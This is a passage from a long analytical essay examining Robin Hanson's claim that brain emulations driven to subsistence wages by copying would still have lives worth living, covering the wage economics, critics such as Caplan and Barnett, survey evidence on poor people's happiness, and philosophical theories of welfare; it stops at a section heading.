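# Would low-wage emulated minds have lives worth living? The argument and the evidence from happiness research

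## Emulated minds and why their wages would fall to subsistence

A brain emulation is software that models one particular human brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that if emulations became cheap to make, they would take over nearly all work, and competition among them would push their wages down to subsistence, the level that just covers the cost of staying alive and working. For an emulation, that cost is mainly hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson also holds that most of these poor and extremely numerous workers would have lives worth living, and he supports this by pointing to the many poor people today who report being happy.

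That second claim draws more on philosophy and survey research than on economics. But it applies only if wages would fall that far, and the case that they would rests almost entirely on the fact that emulated workers, unlike human ones, can be copied by anyone with the file and a spare machine.

### What an emulation is and how one might be made

In his first account, an article in the futurist magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson compares emulation to moving a program onto a new kind of computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program if she knows the language it was written in. Similarly, engineers would need to know how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) respond to one another and how those units connect in the brain they are copying, but not how the whole brain produces a thought.

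An emulation differs from an AI system trained on data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the brain's outputs a "simulation". Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

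To make an emulated mind, researchers would record the activity of the living brain, preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace every neuron through them. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging one mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and human correction of the traces another 7 to 21 billion. The researchers would also need a model of how each cell behaves, because a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Finally, they would need hardware, which for a human brain would mean something like an entire data centre, and a real or virtual body through which the emulation could sense and act.

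In September 2026 Google Research announced, in *A connectomics milestone*, a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Demonstrations followed, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, warned excited readers that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports scientists' estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and probably a few decades for a human one.

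### How copying drives the wage down

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and does not care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have all her memories and training, but the original would keep her job, her spouse and the painting on her wall. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on the wage it could earn. She may agree even if the copy must borrow to buy its own hardware, provided the wage leaves enough after repayments. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the number of lawyers rises and the wage falls to the lowest she would accept for a copy.

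Suppose 1,000 human lawyers each earn 30 dollars an hour, and an emulated lawyer costs 10 dollars an hour to run, including whatever small comforts she needs to keep working well. The first emulated lawyer brings in 20 dollars an hour more than she costs, which she, her lender and her employer can split, so somebody pays for a second. As copies accumulate, clients run out of urgent work and the wage falls to 25 dollars, then 20. A new copy still brings in 10 dollars an hour more than she costs, so copying continues. It stops when the wage reaches 10 dollars, because another copy would earn less than she costs to run.

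How many copies this takes depends on how quickly extra workers depress the wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard production function for a closely related argument:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b. If A and K are fixed and a is 0.5 (another invented figure), the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. Cutting it to a third, from 30 to 10 dollars an hour, therefore takes nine times as many lawyers, or 9,000. Total pay in the profession still triples, from 30,000 to 90,000 dollars an hour. The human lawyers also earn 10 dollars an hour, and if a human needs 15 to live, none of them can live off the work.

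Suppose the running cost then halves to 5 dollars an hour. Each copy now earns 5 dollars an hour more than she costs to run, so copying resumes and continues until there are 36,000 lawyers earning 5 dollars an hour. Cheaper hardware has led to more lawyers and cheaper contracts, but each lawyer is no richer or poorer, because 5 dollars now buys the same hour of running time that 10 dollars bought before. The money wage is therefore a poor guide to how an emulation lives. How well she lives depends more on what the running cost includes and on whether any of her wage is left over.

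Emulations may well earn more than it costs to run them. Hanson concedes that few productive people today would agree to work at subsistence, and that wages would settle higher if people's values stayed as they are. But he argues that a handful of willing people would be enough to bring wages down, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Their copies would fill the market, and their preferences would become typical. Even then, he expects pay to stay above the physical minimum. In 1994 he expected emulations to give up only the "frills" that do not raise productivity enough to cover their cost. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

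That is a loose bound. Four times 10 dollars is 40, which is more than the human lawyers originally earned, so the prediction implies a fall in wages only where hardware has become cheap relative to human pay. Hanson also uses "subsistence" both for a worker paid exactly her running cost and for one paid four times as much, though their lives would be rather different.

Wages would fall even for the talented. Gifted workers earn high pay because they are scarce, and copying would end that scarcity by making the best lawyer as easy to supply as the average janitor. Wages would still vary with the cost of training for a task, but Hanson expects most other premiums to vanish and employers to hire relatively more of the kinds of worker who are expensive today.

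### Why Malthus might be right this time

Economists call such an outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages sink to near subsistence. The model describes most of history before industrialisation fairly well. Farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly, and population growth absorbed the gains. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth, and wages in industrial countries rose far above subsistence and stayed there. Bryan Caplan (2016), Hanson's colleague and frequent critic, calls the model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. But he thinks it would finally apply to minds that people can copy like software. His agreement with Hanson on this point carries some weight because he rejects much else in the book.

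One reason for the difference is that emulations could be copied much faster than people can be raised. Parents need most of two decades to raise a worker, and an economy can easily outgrow its workforce in that time. A copy would start out as a trained adult, so the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories made the hardware to run them. Better technology would still raise what each worker produces, as it did in the nineteenth century, but new copies could push wages back down almost as soon as the gain appeared.

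The other reason, which seems more important, is choice. Many people in rich countries have chosen small families. Hanson regards this as a temporary aberration that evolution will eventually correct, a speculative view that readers can reject without much damage to his argument about emulations. The growth of a human population depends on what most people want, because a couple who want ten children cannot populate a country within a generation. But one emulated lawyer willing to be copied could fill her entire profession, so the typical attitude to copying hardly matters among emulations, and the most willing competent worker sets the wage.

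The argument applies to any worker that can be copied, including one that isn't an emulation. Barnett applies it to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology able to substitute for human workers in every task. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He allows that wages might hold steady or rise for years, because such systems would also speed up research and the building of capital. He is pessimistic about the long run, when innovation approaches physical limits and land and energy stay scarce. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be well below what a human needs to spend on food.

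Barnett says that he is writing about human wages and not human welfare, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity. Hanson expects much the same for the humans in his scenario. In a 2011 Econlib post, Caplan summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", where Julian Simon, an economist optimistic about population growth, stands for prosperity. Hanson's question about welfare therefore concerns the robots, who in his scenario have human minds and must live on what they earn.

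### What such a life would contain

Most of *The Age of Em* covers subjects such as cities, law and finance, and only a few of its predictions concern how an emulation's life would go. Emulations would work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. (The typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, so its day would last under two minutes of ordinary time.) They would work in plain virtual offices and spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or dirt. This doesn't guarantee that they would be spared these things, but it does differ from human poverty, in which low income and hunger tend to go together.

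Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An emulation would copy herself at the start of the working day, and the copy would do one task, often lasting an hour of experienced time, and then end or retire. Hanson expects emulations to think of this as something they choose not to remember, not as death. That would not settle whether it is bad for the copy.

The workers would also be copies of very few people. Hanson predicts that most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, a group about as select as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. A trillion poor emulations would therefore vary far less in temperament than the people of a single poor town do now.

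### What would have to hold, and what could prevent it

The wage argument depends on several conditions, most of which Hanson states. Enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and they must not organise to limit competition. Governments must leave copying and hiring largely alone, and courts must enforce the loans that pay for new copies. The condition about organising deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because Hanson himself suggests that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their wages up and recover the cost of training. If only a few such families had mastered a trade, they could hold wages above running cost for some time.

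His scenario also assumes that emulations arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities. That looked more plausible in 2016 than it does now, because a human emulation is probably decades away and Barnett sees a serious chance that AI will displace human labour within twenty years. If such AI comes first and does the work more cheaply, there may never be a large emulated workforce. This possibility makes low-wage emulations less likely to exist, but it doesn't affect whether their lives would be worth living if they did.

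Wei Dai, replying to Hanson's blog posts on the long-run future, collected six ways of escaping subsistence in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. He had humanity in general in mind, and some of the six carry over to emulations better than others:

- A world government or a single superpower limits population everywhere. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, but thinks the surveillance it would need is hard to manage.
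- Strong defences let individual nations or communities limit their own numbers and keep outsiders out. Hanson replied that this might protect incomes inside those borders without raising the global median.
- Nations with too many people and too few machines lose wealth and power, and so learn to restrain their numbers. Hanson told Dai to study growth theory, which is not much of a rebuttal, and Dai went on to suggest that military competition might reward a high ratio of capital to labour.
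- Growth continues without limit. Hanson thinks known physics argues against this, and growth would in any case have to keep ahead of copying.
- Ideas that spread by diverting people's resources away from having children keep the upper hand. This looks weaker for emulations, since a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly, including a taste for making copies.
- War, disease or some other disaster repeatedly cuts the population. Survivors might live well, but few would call it a solution.

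In the discussion below the list, one commenter added that, as Carl Shulman had suggested, specialised AI systems without feelings might do most of the work more efficiently. Wages could then fall to any level without any worker suffering.

Political control seems the most realistic of these routes. In 1994 Hanson expected that voters might demand a ban, but argued that without a world government it would only cause a delay, because some country would go ahead or people would copy in secret. He preferred to tax emulations and their copies and give the proceeds to those who lose out, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich. His point about bans is fair if the aim is to stop the technology everywhere, but a partial ban could still greatly reduce the number of poor emulations. It is also much harder to predict what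 governments will permit than to work out what would happen to wages if they permitted everything. Hanson says the book describes what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, and the wage prediction is best read as subject to that condition.

### Whether there would be anyone to be poor

Any claim about an emulation's welfare assumes that emulations would have conscious experiences. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some people would doubt this. He argued that an emulation must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe that it does. He was predicting what people will believe, and they could be mistaken.

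Caplan doubts most directly that emulations would be conscious. In his 2011 post he remarked that if robots have no mental states, they no more consume wages than his toaster eats bread. In a June 2016 post on Econlib, he wrote that if emulations are conscious their lives will be "hard, if not hellish", and then asked why mere simulations would be conscious at all. He did not argue that they would not be, and one reader asked what he thought computers were missing. His question is also persuasive partly because it uses the word "simulation". On the definitions that Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation shares the brain's causal organisation as well as its behaviour. People who think consciousness depends on that organisation therefore have good reason to expect it in an emulation, unlike those who think it depends on living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside the question of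 whether emulations would be conscious, and no experiment at present could settle it.

Whether an emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain was scanned is a separate question. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival, and found them divided on whether emulation would count as revival. The answer matters a great deal to anyone hoping to wake up as software, but much less here, because a conscious copy's life can go well or badly whether or not it is the same person as the original. The rest of this discussion assumes that emulations would be conscious.

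## The argument that lives near subsistence are worth living

Hanson has held since 1994 that most poor emulations would find life worth living, but his reasons have changed. He first relied on what emulations would choose, and later mostly on what poor human lives are like. The later argument is better known, and it needs more premises than his brief statements of it suggest.

### From choice to comparison

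"If Uploads Come First", the 1994 Extropy article, counts a copy's life as worth living if the copy would think it better to have existed than not. The contract lawyer applies this test before she agrees to be copied. If every emulation applies it accurately, voluntary copying cannot push wages below the level at which some competent worker expects her copies to be glad they exist. Hanson concluded that emulations would not consider it bad to grow poorer per head, because by agreeing to be copied they would have shown that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared them to parents who take on the expense of children and give up a life of leisure.

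This argument doesn't depend on how peasants or poor people feel about their lives, but it has gaps. The original decides before the copy exists, and she may guess wrong about its life. She may also just like having copies around, as Hanson allows, and in that case her choice is better evidence of what she wants than of how the copy will fare. The same is true of parents' decisions to have children. The argument also covers only copies made with permission. Hanson warned in the article that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labour.

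In the post *Lift Up Your Eyes* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers people who keep asking why trillions of emulations on near-subsistence wages don't horrify him. He refers them to an earlier post, "Poor Folks Do Smile", and restates its point that poor people's lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich people's, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. Since abstract words seem not to persuade people, he recommends a documentary, which he hadn't yet seen, about Haitians finding joy after the devastation of their country. He later added a survey in which Nigeria and Mexico ranked happiest. The filmmakers shot the documentary in five days and wanted to show a side of Haiti beyond poverty and violence, so it is weak evidence about how most Haitian lives go. But it may well help readers imagine joy in poor people's lives, which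 seems to be what Hanson intended.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) that Caplan quotes in a critical June 2016 post on Econlib, Hanson tries to reassure readers who find subsistence wages scary. He writes that such wages applied in effect to almost all animals that ever lived, to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and to a billion humans still. He then lists ways an emulation's poverty would be milder than a human's. On the book's website, Hanson sums up the result as "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

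### The argument in numbered premises

Together, these statements give roughly the following argument. The numbering and some of the wording are not Hanson's, and he might object to parts of this reconstruction.

1. Most emulations would live near subsistence.
2. So did almost all humans before industry, and so do many people today.
3. Most of those human lives were, or are, worth living.
4. Emulations' lives would be at least as good as those human lives in the respects that matter.
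5. So most emulations would have lives worth living.
6. Adding such lives makes the future better.

Premises 1 to 4 are meant to support statement 5, the modest conclusion, which is about how life would go for the emulations themselves. They don't bear directly on statement 6, the strong conclusion, which is about whether a future with these emulations is better than one without them.

**Premise 1** is an economic claim, supported by the wage argument already described. Replying to a 2016 review of the book, Hanson guessed that 10 per cent above subsistence would be typical, with variation between individuals. That is much closer to subsistence than the factor of four in the book. Yet the reviewer had found most of these emulations so comfortable that it seemed wrong to treat them as objects of charity. Both descriptions could be accurate, because virtual comforts may cost very little to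 supply.

**Premise 2** is the historical claim that nearly all animals and most humans have lived near subsistence. Caplan objects less to its truth than to its use as reassurance. He imagines telling a middle-class American parent that their child will earn a subsistence wage, but that this hardly matters because nearly every animal and most humans in history lived that way. The parent would feel worse. Caplan is right that being common doesn't make a fate good. The historical claim is reassuring only to a reader who already accepts premise 3, that most of those lives were worth living.

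Historians also have reasons to be careful with the claim itself. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on a history blog, gives a rough chronology. Humans appeared about 300,000 years ago but did not reach all the major continents until about 15,000 years ago. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the American Great Plains and the Eurasian steppe were still grazing land until the last 150 years. The essay warns that it is easy to treat agrarian societies as if they had always existed. This matters because Malthus's model describes where a population ends up once it has filled the available land. People who were still moving into new land may have lived some way above the minimum, and if they did, their lives are weaker evidence about life at the minimum. This somewhat weakens premise 2 as a claim about "almost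 all" humans. It doesn't affect the part about people alive today, which also has the most direct evidence about welfare.

The argument depends most on Premise 3, which combines an empirical claim with a philosophical one. Surveys can show how people rate their lives, but deciding which ratings indicate a life worth living takes a philosophical judgment. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, Hanson relies on the finding that even in poor nations far more people call themselves "very happy" or "quite happy" than "not very" or "not at all" happy. This is at least the right kind of figure, because it concerns how many people are doing well rather than an average.

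There is less evidence about earlier periods. Nobody surveyed medieval peasants, so researchers look for living people whose way of life resembles an older one. The essay *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, on the blog Cold Takes, discusses an average of 5.83 on a 7-point scale from such a group. It suggests that a number this high reflects how people understood the survey and what they thought it expected of them, but it would call for much more research if dozens of further studies agreed. Surveys of adults also leave out the large share of children who died young before industrialization. If premise 3 is about most human lives, and not just most lives that reached adulthood, then it depends a good deal on how one judges a life that ended at age two. Hanson could avoid this problem by dropping the past from the argument and relying on poor adults today, which would barely weaken his case for statement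 5.

**Premise 4** compares a human life with one that nobody has lived, so it can only rest on predictions. Besides freedom from hunger and pain, Hanson expects automation to leave most emulations with jobs that are at least modestly challenging. He also expects poverty to be less shameful where nearly everyone is poor, and he thinks emulations could be guaranteed a comfortable retirement once they were no longer competitive.

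Caplan asks why the owners of emulations wouldn't use hunger, pain and death as threats. Hanson answers in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Where workers could not quit, as under Stalin and Hitler, their masters used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Caplan's argument seems better, at least about workers who can't leave. Hanson also replies that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That is true of the profit from underpaying workers, since an owner can take little from a worker who earns only her keep, but it is less convincing about cruelty that raises output. If threats made workers even slightly more productive, competition would reward owners who used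 them. So premise 4 depends heavily on emulations having the legal right and the practical ability to leave.

Some of Hanson's earlier writing also counts against premise 4. In blog posts from October 2010, reprinted in the collection *Our Past*, he writes that farmers have more self-control and self-sacrifice than foragers, which makes them more stressed and suicidal. He adds that farming societies enforced norms partly through fear, which works best on poor people for whom death is close. As people grow richer they drift back towards forager ways, and he expects this to make them happier and more relaxed. But he predicts that farmer ways would suit emulations better. Low incomes might help fear-based enforcement take hold again, and religious emulations might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version arrived. On this account, the emulated economy would undo a change that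 has been making people happier. A stressed, obedient farmer may still have had a life worth living, so the posts don't contradict premise 3. However, they suggest that emulations would escape hunger and sickness but still face some of the worse features of poor societies, which the list of comforts in *The Age of Em* leaves out.

### Why "most" and "on average" come apart

Suppose premises 1 to 4 are all true. Whether statement 5 follows depends on what "at least as good" means in premise 4.

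The average welfare of a group can be negative even when most of its members have lives worth living. Suppose each life is given a score, and a score below zero means that the life is bad for the person living it. If 90 farmers score +1 and ten who are chronically ill score −20, the average is −1.1. If every emulation scores −0.5, the emulations have a higher average than the farmers, but none of them has a life worth living. The average can also be positive when most lives are bad. If 60 people score −1 and 40 score +5, the average is +1.4.

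The argument requires more than half of emulations to have lives worth living, so it isn't enough for them to do better on average. The natural way to support this is to argue that the share of emulations with lives worth living would be at least as large as the share of poor humans. It is hard to be confident of that, because emulations would be copies of about a thousand people doing similar work in similar conditions. A moderate error about those conditions might change whether nearly all of them have lives worth living. An error of the same size about the poor of a human country would change this for only some of them, because they differ widely in temperament and luck.

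The argument also depends on what counts as one life. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview from a digital economy research group at MIT, Hanson says that most emulations would be short-lived copies. If each copy counts as one life, then "most emulations" refers mainly to these copies, and no poor human has ever had a life like theirs. The comparison with poor humans works much better for emulations who continue for years.

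### From good lives to a better future

Someone could accept statement 5 and still not be glad that the emulations exist. Statement 6 also requires that a life that is good for the person living it makes the world better by existing. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and no experiment or survey would settle it.

The blog post *Utilitarianism* (2026), on Crooked Timber, disagrees. It argues that the classical utilitarians wanted policy to serve the existing community and the children who would actually be born to it, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people who might raise the sum of happiness. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, another Cold Takes essay, asks whether we should value a good life at all if it would otherwise never have happened. Its author says that effective altruists commonly answer yes, but he feels conflicted. *In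 Defence of Repugnance* defends a stronger claim than Hanson's, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller population of happy people. It argues that every theory built to avoid this conclusion has consequences that are even harder to believe. Statement 6 is easier to accept than that claim, because it only compares a world with the same world plus some extra people.

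Even a reader who thinks that extra good lives make the world better needs more than statement 5 to reach the strong conclusion. Suppose 99 emulations in every 100 score +1, and the other is a stolen copy who is being tortured and scores −200. Nearly all of them have lives worth living, but the total for each hundred is −101. Hanson's 1994 worry about piracy is therefore a bigger problem for the strong conclusion than for the modest one.

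The modest conclusion still matters to people who reject the strong one. Most people who see no reason to create happy people would agree that creating miserable ones is wrong. If statement 5 were false, they would have a serious objection to letting the emulated workforce grow.

### Hanson and Armstrong on past lives

Hanson defended both conclusions in an online discussion with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has also worried about emulations that are unhappy and yet want to live. Armstrong wanted to avoid the Malthusian future. Hanson replied that Armstrong apparently thought the typical human life in history had not been worth living, and would prefer that those people had never existed. If so, Hanson argued, Armstrong must see people like himself as a rare exception. He would naturally fear descendants who lived more like his ancestors, and would most want change to stop while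 people like him were still in charge.

Armstrong answered that he would rather those past lives had been better than more numerous. He also denied wanting to preserve people like himself. He would welcome a world without mathematicians, academics or men, or without any copy of him, if that were necessary to avoid the Malthusian outcome. He wanted more freedom and more fun, and objected to a world with little individual choice and a great deal of death. Hanson thought the word "death" was misleading. He said that any competitive world contains plenty of death if one counts broadly enough, but it doesn't follow that individuals would often feel terror at the prospect.

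Another participant asked Hanson whether people should work towards this future or against it, and he said it depended on the alternative. Asked to compare it with life now, he answered that the human population would exist in either case, living about as well, and that there would also be trillions of emulations with lives worth living. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. This is his plainest endorsement of statement 6, but it doesn't support statement 5, because the comparison assumes that the emulations' lives are worth living. He also thought that people could not choose between emulations and a world without them, though they could perhaps bring emulations a little sooner or make the transition more stable.

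One participant wondered if Hanson had decided that the outcome was inevitable and then talked himself into liking it. Caplan, in his friendlier Econlib post, described Hanson's view as "sweet grapes", an attempt to persuade readers that they will like the future once they have it. They may be right about Hanson's motives, but that isn't a reason to reject any of the six statements.

Someone can reject statement 6 without having a low opinion of past lives. A person can believe that a medieval farmer's life was good for her, feel no wish that she had never been born, and also believe that one more such farmer doesn't in itself improve the world. This position is coherent, and *Utilitarianism* ascribes something close to it to the classical utilitarians. Armstrong's claim was weaker still. He preferred better lives to more lives, which is a view about how to trade one against the other. Hanson's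 comparison involved no trade, since the humans in it lost nothing. One could agree with Hanson that adding the emulations would be an improvement, and with Armstrong that adding fewer but much happier emulations would be a greater one.

The charge does apply to critics who think that lives of low but positive welfare make the world worse, for instance by bringing down the average. They have to explain why the same wasn't true of most of their ancestors' lives. One reply in the discussion was that a moral theory needs to be consistent only about the future, since nobody can choose the past. That avoids the problem, but if the farmer's life and the emulation's life are equally good for those who live them, it is hard to see why it should matter when they live.

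## What it means for a life to be worth living

People may call a life worth living because it contains more good than bad, because the person would rather go on living than die, or because it meets some decent standard. A life can pass one of these tests and fail another. In this report, a life is worth living if its total welfare is above zero, where welfare is how well the life goes for the one who lives it.

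The phrase "for the one who lives it" excludes moral value and benefits to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good, and good for other people, without being good for the donor. Similarly, an emulated lawyer's work may help her clients a lot without benefiting her. Smuts (2013), in *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living*, uses "worth" more broadly. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does not improve his own welfare, and Smuts thinks that a life of great suffering might still be worth living. Someone who agrees with him could consider many emulated lives worth living even if their total welfare is below zero.

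### Adding up welfare over a life

The simplest way to get a total is to score each day and add up the scores:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A person's total welfare over her life is W = w₁ + … + wₙ, where w₁ is her welfare on the first day and wₙ is her welfare on the last. Her welfare on a day is positive if the day is good for her, negative if it is bad, and zero if it is neither, as a day of dreamless sleep would be. Her life is worth living if W is above zero.

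Suppose a worker's five working days each score −1 and her two free days each score +4, so that her week totals +3. If all her weeks are like this, her life is worth living even though most of her days are bad. A life can also fail to be worth living when most of its days are good, for example if every week has six days at +1 and one day of severe pain at −8, for a total of −2. Whether a life is worth living therefore depends on how good or bad the days are as well as on how many there are of each kind.

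For emulations, the result also depends on where one life stops and another starts. Suppose the same worker pauses herself from Monday to Friday and makes a new short-lived copy for each working day. The week is now divided among six lives: hers, which scores +8, and those of the five copies, which score −1 each. The total is still +3, but five of the six lives are not worth living. One could avoid this result by treating the original's remembered past as part of each copy's life, but that past would then be counted several times.

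The sum also leaves out the order of events. Some philosophers think order matters, and would prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and declines, even if the days add up to the same total. Others doubt that one can assess welfare at a moment at all, and would judge only the whole life. These worries are reasonable for a long life, but they matter less for a copy that lasts an hour, because an hour of routine work leaves little time for a life to improve or decline.

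The sum only weighs the good in a life against the bad in the same life, so we can define zero without comparing the life to never having existed. Philosophers dispute whether that comparison makes sense. David Heyd argues that it doesn't, because a world can be good or bad for someone only if she exists in it. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, finds this hard to accept about a child whom someone knowingly creates for a short life of little but pain. He adds that Heyd's reasoning seems to imply that death can't harm anyone either, which Heyd denies.

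### What counts as welfare

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a day good or bad into three families, following a scheme that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Their differences show up clearly in the case of an emulated lawyer who works almost all her waking hours, owns nothing and is cheerful.

**Pleasure and pain.** Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasures minus pains. *The Elements of Well-Being* defines a pleasure as an experience that someone finds attractive solely because of how it feels. On this view, the lawyer's life is clearly worth living, provided that she feels cheerful and isn't just pretending to for her employer. Her poverty and long hours matter only if they make her feel worse.

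The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake and concluded that something besides experience must matter. This objection applies less to the lawyer than one might expect, because her contracts and colleagues are real even though her office is virtual.

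Another objection starts from a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels very slight pleasure for as long as you like. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life is better, and many people reject that conclusion. They could also deny that centuries of mild good cheer would make the lawyer's life better than a fulfilling human one. This objection counts against ranking her life so highly, but it doesn't show that her life falls below zero.

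**Satisfied desires.** Desire accounts hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If someone fails in the central project of her life and never finds out, a desire theorist counts the failure as a loss to her, while a hedonist does not. So the lawyer's cheerfulness doesn't settle whether her life goes well. If she mainly wants to do good legal work, it does. If she badly wants a child or a home of her own, her life may go badly even though she stays cheerful.

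It also matters which desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or gardener would be like. His choice is poor evidence of what is best for him, so many theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A test case for this version is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, but others disagree.

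The lawyer seems closer to the grass-counter than to the monk. She remembers having weekends off as a human, so if she still prefers to work, it is hard to attribute that to ignorance. However, she may have come to want only what she can get.

A person's judgement of her own life roughly fits this family, because judging her life satisfactory is much like finding that it matches what she wants from life overall.

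Objective list theorists hold that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desires are good for people in themselves. Their lists often include friendship, knowledge and freedom. The lawyer has knowledge, and perhaps friends at work, but very little freedom. Owning nothing may matter too, if it leaves her dependent on her employer.

Whether her total is above zero then depends on whether lacking a good counts as zero or as a negative. Suppose her knowledge, friendships and good mood are worth +3. Her total stays at +3 if having no freedom adds nothing, but falls to −2 if living under someone else's control is bad in itself and scores −5. Philosophers have written much more about the goods on such lists than about the bads, so the theory is of limited help here.

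Critics call these accounts elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid account, in which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. The lawyer's cheerfulness would then be both good in itself and a condition for benefiting from other goods.

So the lawyer's life is most clearly worth living for a hedonist, probably worth living for most desire theorists, and uncertain for a list theorist. In the evidence about poor humans, reports of their moods matter most to a hedonist, and their ratings of their lives matter most to a desire theorist. A list theorist would also want to know whether poor people have friends and can leave their jobs.

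None of these accounts determines how anyone may treat the lawyer. Her life can be good for her even if her employer wrongs her by denying her a day off.

### Starting a life and continuing one

Whether a life is worth continuing depends only on what is still to come, which makes it a different question from whether the life is worth living. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, gives death a value of zero and asks what the rest of a person's life would add. The life is worth continuing if the rest would add 100 units, but not if it would add −100.

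A life can be worth continuing without being worth living overall, and vice versa. Someone whose life so far totals −100, and who can expect +30 from the rest of it, has a life worth continuing but not, overall, a life worth living. Someone whose life so far totals +100, and who can expect −20 from the rest, has a life that is worth living overall but not worth continuing.

David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, applies different standards to starting a life and continuing one. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even though many people who already exist may have reason to go on living. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he bases this partly on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it.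 A person who never exists therefore avoids all the pain of a life and loses nothing by missing its pleasures. On this argument, any life with some pain in it is worse than never existing, however much pleasure it contains.

Benatar defends the asymmetry by pointing to common beliefs that it would explain. He says we are rightly sad about people suffering far away but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. He also says that most philosophers who have written on the subject accept that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Thaddeus Metz explains that last belief more simply, by proposing that people may create someone if and only if that person's life would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this restates the belief without explaining it. His reply is fair, but someone can find the belief plausible without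 thinking it needs a deeper explanation, especially one that counts against every birth.

Other philosophers set a lower standard for starting a life than Benatar does, but one still higher than the standard for continuing a life. Most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, but according to Benatar, most of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Bayne doubts that this reveals two standards. People may be thinking that the parents should have had a different child with better prospects, which doesn't imply that this child's life is bad. He also asks whether it would be wrong to create a person without a limb in a world where everyone lacked one. He prefers a single standard for starting and continuing a life, roughly that its goods outweigh its harms.

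Bayne's view seems more plausible, and it is close to the definition used here. Benatar's view would also be an odd objection to low-wage emulations in particular. If any pain makes a life not worth starting, then the lives of well-paid emulations and rich humans aren't worth starting either, and there is no point in asking how happy the poor are.

Leak argues that Benatar can't keep his two questions apart, because Benatar also thinks that most lives go much worse than people believe. If so, Leak says, the rest of most people's lives would be bad on balance, and death would be good for them overall. Leak notes that this result might be a reason to reject Benatar's position, and many readers will see it as one.

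### Wanting to live, being glad to have lived, and living decently

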